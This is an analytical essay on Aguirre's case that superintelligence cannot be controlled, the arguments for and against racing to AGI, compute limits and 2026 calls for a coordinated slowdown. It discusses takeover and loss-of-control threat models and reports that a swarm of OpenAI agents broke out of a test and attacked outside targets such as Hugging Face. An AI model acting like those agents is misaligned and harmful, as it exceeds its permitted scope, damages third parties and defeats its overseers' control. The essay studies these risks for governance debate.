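"Control Inversion" is Aguirre's fullest case that AGI would be a bad prize. He defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not reliably control superintelligence in this sense, for reasons that don't all depend on the AI being hostile.

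If the system's goals differ from those of its controllers, they have to compete with something faster and better at strategy to control it. Even if its goals match theirs perfectly, it thinks too fast and in too much depth for people to direct it meaningfully. Companies are also developing it under competition and economic pressure to hand over more and more decisions, so they are unlikely to put strong controls in place even if these exist.

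He illustrates the difference in speed with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the rest of the company. In one eight-hour day for the executive, the staff work 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. By the time the executive has read a report, the staff have moved on to something else. Even completely loyal staff would have to make nearly all the decisions themselves. Clark concludes that people could survive superintelligence and still lose their power without meaning to.

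The comparison shows why an off switch is not enough, but slow owners do sometimes control fast organisations. Shareholders who know little about a company's daily work rely on auditors, managers and courts. Auditors that could keep up with a superintelligence would have to be AI systems too, and someone would have to make sure they were trustworthy. So the idea of AI supervisors doesn't refute Aguirre, but it is an approach researchers can try.

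A country might also hope to build a controllable AGI, stop short of superintelligence and use the AGI against its rivals. Aguirre replies that superintelligence would follow much sooner than people assume, because even modestly superhuman systems have several ways to improve themselves. If he is wrong about that, a winner might keep its advantage for years.

Aguirre also concedes that controlled superintelligence might be technically possible. Developers would use formally verified systems, whose behaviour they can check by mathematical proof, and expand them gradually with extreme care. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current practice. His concession suggests that a country with a large enough lead could stop hurrying and take this slower route.

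### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for something like this in "Situational Awareness" (2024). He expects AI to take over AI research, so that a lead of a year or two could bring a military advantage as decisive as the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. If China will pursue superintelligence whatever the United States does, an American pause only changes who gets it. He also thinks a large lead is safer than a small one, because a country two years ahead can spend some of that time on safety and still finish first, while a country two months ahead has no time to spare.

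In an interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, all Nobel-level in every field. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he proposed that democracies secure a lead, restrict their adversaries' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that cooperate. The offer to share partly answers Aguirre, since countries that expect to benefit have less reason to attack. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Amodei added that a temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can help build better AI.

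Amodei became more cautious during 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) favoured limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. He wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe (Semafor). He supported using AI to weaken autocracies from within but insisted that democracies should not become like them, and he worried that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button" (The Decoder). By June he was writing that export controls and transparency laws were "not enough". In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) concluded that companies must slow down, but he still held that not building the technology could leave "AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

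These positions are compatible if the democracies are far enough ahead to slow down without losing their lead. Amodei's critics doubt that the democracies are that far ahead, or that they should slow down to find out. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks slowing down would help China. Karpf notes that Amodei is asking for a slower race while running the company that is winning it.

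Aguirre's main reply to people who argue for racing is that they assume a country can control the AGI it builds. He also argues that AI tools can provide most of the benefits, including real national defence, without AGI. Tools would probably not be enough against a rival with an obedient AGI, so this second argument works only if he is right that no rival could have one for long.

Tegmark put the objection more sharply in "The Hopium Wars" (2024), a reply to Amodei's proposal for democracies to lead in AI. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the race to AGI a suicide race because everyone loses if anyone finishes before people know how to control the result. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a case in "Against Racing to AGI" (2025) that depends less on disaster being certain. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and nuclear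 instability, that winning might not bring complete domination, and that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, could achieve most of the hoped-for benefits of racing at much lower risk.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh everything else, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This is a problem for the case for racing, because the more powerful AI is, the harder it should be to control.

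Despite these objections, a leader could in principle use its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner argues. But nobody knows how long it would take to learn to control superintelligence, so nobody can say whether two years would be enough. The leader would also have to be willing to use the time that way. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors in 2026, and METR found that its progress had sped up. Amodei then asked for a slower pace, but from the whole industry. A country that feared China would be under much the same pressure to wait for China to slow down too.

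## Whether the race can be stopped

Aguirre agrees with many defenders of racing that nobody can end the race by stopping alone. He writes in *Keep the Future Human* that as long as one racer carries on, the others feel they have to keep going. But he doesn't accept that this makes AGI inevitable, an idea he calls "a choice masquerading as fate".

He points out that the only known way to build powerful general AI is to run enormous computations on scarce and expensive hardware. Somebody has to approve and pay for every large training run, so in one sense it is easy not to build AGI.

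This shows that AGI depends on human decisions, but those decisions can trap other people. Depositors choose to withdraw their money in a bank run, yet none of them can end it by leaving their own savings in the bank. Governments made bank runs rarer by insuring deposits, which gave people less reason to worry about what other depositors would do. Aguirre needs a similar measure for AI that would give developers less reason to worry about what their rivals will do.

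He also argues that armed forces have held back before, since they could probably have cloned or genetically engineered soldiers but chose not to. This example is weak, because a cloned soldier takes eighteen years to grow up and no general feared that a rival would field them first. Aguirre admits that the world has a poor record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want. He therefore thinks the United States and China must each decide independently not to build superintelligence, and then make an agreement that assures each that the other is complying.

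### The Cold War precedent

Aguirre's best example of racers changing their minds is the nuclear arms race. In his account, the United States and the Soviet Union came to understand that a nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker even if nobody fired back, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests (nuclear winter). They accepted that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and large arms reductions followed. He thinks AI developers could stop in the same way if they saw that they were in a suicide race.

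The history is less encouraging than he suggests. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued that joint statement 36 years later, in 1985. By then the two countries had more than 60,000 warheads between them. Both had understood since the 1960s that a nuclear war would have no winner, because each could destroy the other in retaliation, but they kept building warheads. Scientists published the main work on nuclear winter only in 1983, and it is hard to separate its influence from Gorbachev's own views and the weakness of the Soviet economy.

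The two governments also needed ways to check on each other. Under their 1972 agreements, each could count the other's missile launchers by satellite. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went much further. It let each country send inspectors to the other's bases and station them outside one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years.

If AGI is only years away, nobody has 36 years to learn this lesson. AI is also harder to count than missiles, since a data centre looks much the same from above whatever it is computing. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties. Still, the Cold War shows that hostile countries can agree on limits without trusting each other if they can inspect each other.

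### Why changed beliefs are not enough

A simple example shows how much depends on what the racers believe. The numbers are invented and not Aguirre's. Two countries each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A country that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gets +10, and its rival gets −10. If the winner loses control, both get −100. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The winner keeps control with probability p.

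| This country | Its rival | Average result | If p = 1 | If p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 110p − 100 | 10 | −45 |
| Holds back | Races | 90p − 100 | −10 | −55 |
| Races | Races | 100p − 100 | 0 | −50 |

When control is certain, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Once p, the probability of control, falls below 10/11, or about 91%, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back too. So Aguirre is right that the incentives change when the racers stop believing they can win. But if the rival races, racing is still better, because it gives a country an even chance of winning if control holds. Mistrust could therefore keep two governments or two companies racing even when both are frightened.

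The governments would not need complete trust, though, and they would need less of it the more pessimistic they were about control. In this example, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is greater than p/(10(1 − p)). A government must therefore be more than 90% sure of its rival when p is 90%, more than 40% sure when p is 80%, and more than 10% sure when p is 50%.

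The example also assumes that a second racer doesn't make control harder, but Aguirre thinks it does. Suppose the winner's chance of keeping control is 50% with one racer and 40% with two. If both countries race, each then gets −60, which is worse than the −55 a country gets by letting its rival race alone. With these numbers, a country should stop even without an agreement, which is a stronger conclusion than Aguirre draws. But a government that dreaded its rival's victory much more than −10 implies would still race.

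### Limits on computation

Aguirre would provide assurance by controlling the hardware. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of chips that matter for AI. A few companies, such as Nvidia, design them. He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, more than any model had used by March 2025, and operation at 10^20 FLOP/s. A hundred thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would reach the speed limit and use up the training limit in about four months.

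The chips could help with enforcement. They could be designed to stop working unless an outside "governor" kept renewing their permission, and timing their replies to a signal could show roughly where they are. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be less than 1,500 kilometres away.

In Aguirre's sample plan, the US government first asks companies to pause any training above the limit, and warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't take similar steps. It then brings in registration and rules for hardware. Finally, the United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the chips report to it directly. The conditional pause suits the two-country example because a country takes less risk if it holds back only while its rival does. By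 default, a chip's governor would be its seller, which for many of the best chips means an American company. China would be unlikely to accept that, but Aguirre notes that a chip could require permission from several governors, so that different parties share the power.

He also identifies the plan's main weakness, which is that training a model to a given level of ability may take less computation over time. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given result has fallen 2.5-fold a year. If the computation needed for the most capable AI fell at the same rate, it would drop about 39-fold in four years, and a model trained with 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP could do what had once taken 10^27. After five years, about 10^25 FLOP would be enough, and under Aguirre's plan a company would only have to register a model of that size.

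The agency could keep lowering the limit, but each cut would affect smaller computers and more companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has already made a similar complaint about a bill that Anthropic drafted, which treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Aguirre accepts that limits on computation will get harder to maintain and mainly hopes they will provide more time.

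### From the pause letter to the slowdown calls

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signers included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, within four months of the letter, and the institute acknowledged in June 2026 that no developer had paused.

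Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because there was little useful work to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about safety research but less convincing about governance, since governments could have spent those three years developing the verification methods Amodei now wants.

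In the institute's next big appeal, in October 2025, hundreds of scientists, politicians, entrepreneurs and artists called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). They set no end date, but wanted the prohibition to last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and keep control, along with strong public support.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the AI companies published a joint letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signatories on its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later reached 1,386. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, which in the two-country example amounts to asking for assurance.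 As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted to be able to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei went further on 12 September and said that companies must slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, during a test. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Aguirre had predicted in 2025 that people would probably change their minds only after intense campaigning or "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster", but a fairly minor incident was enough for Amodei.

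Within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, and check that it keeps its safety commitments.
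2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would serve some of the same purposes for rival companies that the inspectors outside missile factories served for rival countries. But Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, so even if everyone agreed to his plan, it would not stop the race in Aguirre's sense.

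The executives have since become more specific. In November Amodei proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. The leading companies had ignored a 2023 request for a six-month pause, so these proposals are good evidence that racers can change their minds. They are much weaker evidence that the companies will act differently, because an executive risks little by asking for a law that the government seems unlikely to pass.

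### How governments have responded

The White House has been hostile to the idea of a slowdown. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Sacks told Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down, and to stop pretending that he needed anyone's permission. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

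Sacks is right that any company is free to slow down by itself, but its rivals may not slow down too. If competitors agree to slow down together, they may break competition law, so they do need the government's help for that.

Sacks has also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. The charge has some merit, because leading companies can afford audits and evaluators more easily than start-ups can, and a limit on progress could protect whoever is ahead. But self-interest doesn't explain the fears themselves. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that these concerns go back decades, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (the testimony is on openparliament.ca). He thinks the executives are desperate for someone to defuse the race but mostly don't believe anyone can. Karpf agrees with Aguirre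 that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but he objects to letting Amodei, or the industry as a whole, set the pace. The best answer to both Sacks and Karpf is for governments, not the companies, to draft the rules.

China has dismissed the slowdown calls as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Its suspicion is understandable, since a country in second place has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it there. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and four months earlier *2028* (2026), from his company Anthropic, had called it essential for America and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party.

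Other governments have been more receptive. At the United Nations in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

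Aguirre responded in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published on 24 September. He called the speeches inspiring and said they should dispel the idea that an AI disaster is inevitable, but he wanted "practical solutions". He asked every country to require licences before companies develop or release AI systems, and to hold companies liable and executives criminally liable for serious harm. He also asked each country to halt the most dangerous work, especially recursive self-improvement, and to ban companies from its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements.

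These demands omit his limits on computation. They also depend less on a treaty than his 2025 plan does, since any country can close its own market. A bloc as rich as the European Union could make a real threat by doing so, but a company could still train whatever it liked at home.

Aguirre added that the companies had "already lost control of their products", which goes too far. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, which is a serious warning, but they did little economic damage, and the incident was far less serious than the permanent loss of control he predicts for superintelligence.

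Aguirre became less favourable towards the companies' change of heart during the year. In June, when Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause, he said that the companies' growing recognition of the need to slow down "should give everyone hope" and offered to work with anyone who agreed. By September he thought calls for pacing were inadequate, and in November he signed the statement condemning Anthropic.

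### Would China comply?

The most common objection to stopping is that China would carry on, openly or in secret. Aguirre replies that the Chinese Communist Party would lose control of China if humanity lost control of AI. A government that values its own power so highly should be unusually worried about a machine that could take that power away. But this argument works only if Chinese leaders accept his view of whether AI can be controlled. A speech from an American campaigner is unlikely to persuade them, though their own scientists or an accident in a Chinese laboratory might.

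His plan also penalizes countries that refuse to join. They would lose access to the best chips, and the United States could lift its pause. The threat over chips weakens as China learns to make its own, so an agreement that relies on it would be easier to reach soon than in ten years. Secret cheating is a harder problem. A large training run needs a lot of hardware and electricity, which helps inspectors, but if training requires less and less computation, cheaters will eventually need much less of both.

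None of this shows that China would comply. It does suggest that the United States could find out by offering a mutual, verified limit, and that it would give up little by making the offer and could resume at once if China refused.

### Does the warning feed the race?

Aguirre's warnings might also make the race worse. If he convinces a government that superintelligence is near, but not that it would be impossible to control, that government has a reason to hurry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the winner-takes-all view of AI that has taken hold in Washington raises the risk of conflict between the United States and China, possibly over Taiwan.

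The two-country example shows how this could happen. Suppose governments come to think that a controlled win is worth +50 to the winner and −50 to the loser, instead of +10 and −10. Racing against a rival that holds back is then the better choice whenever p is above about 67%, instead of about 91%. A government that is 80% confident of keeping control and trusts its rival to hold back would previously have held back too, but would now race.

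So the two halves of Aguirre's message have opposite effects, and he can't be sure that people will believe both. But he puts most of his effort into the half about control, whereas executives who promise cures for most diseases within ten years make the prize look bigger. Keeping quiet about timing wouldn't avoid the danger. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had AGI as their goal long before he wrote his essay, and governments are unlikely to negotiate urgently over a machine they think is fifty years away.
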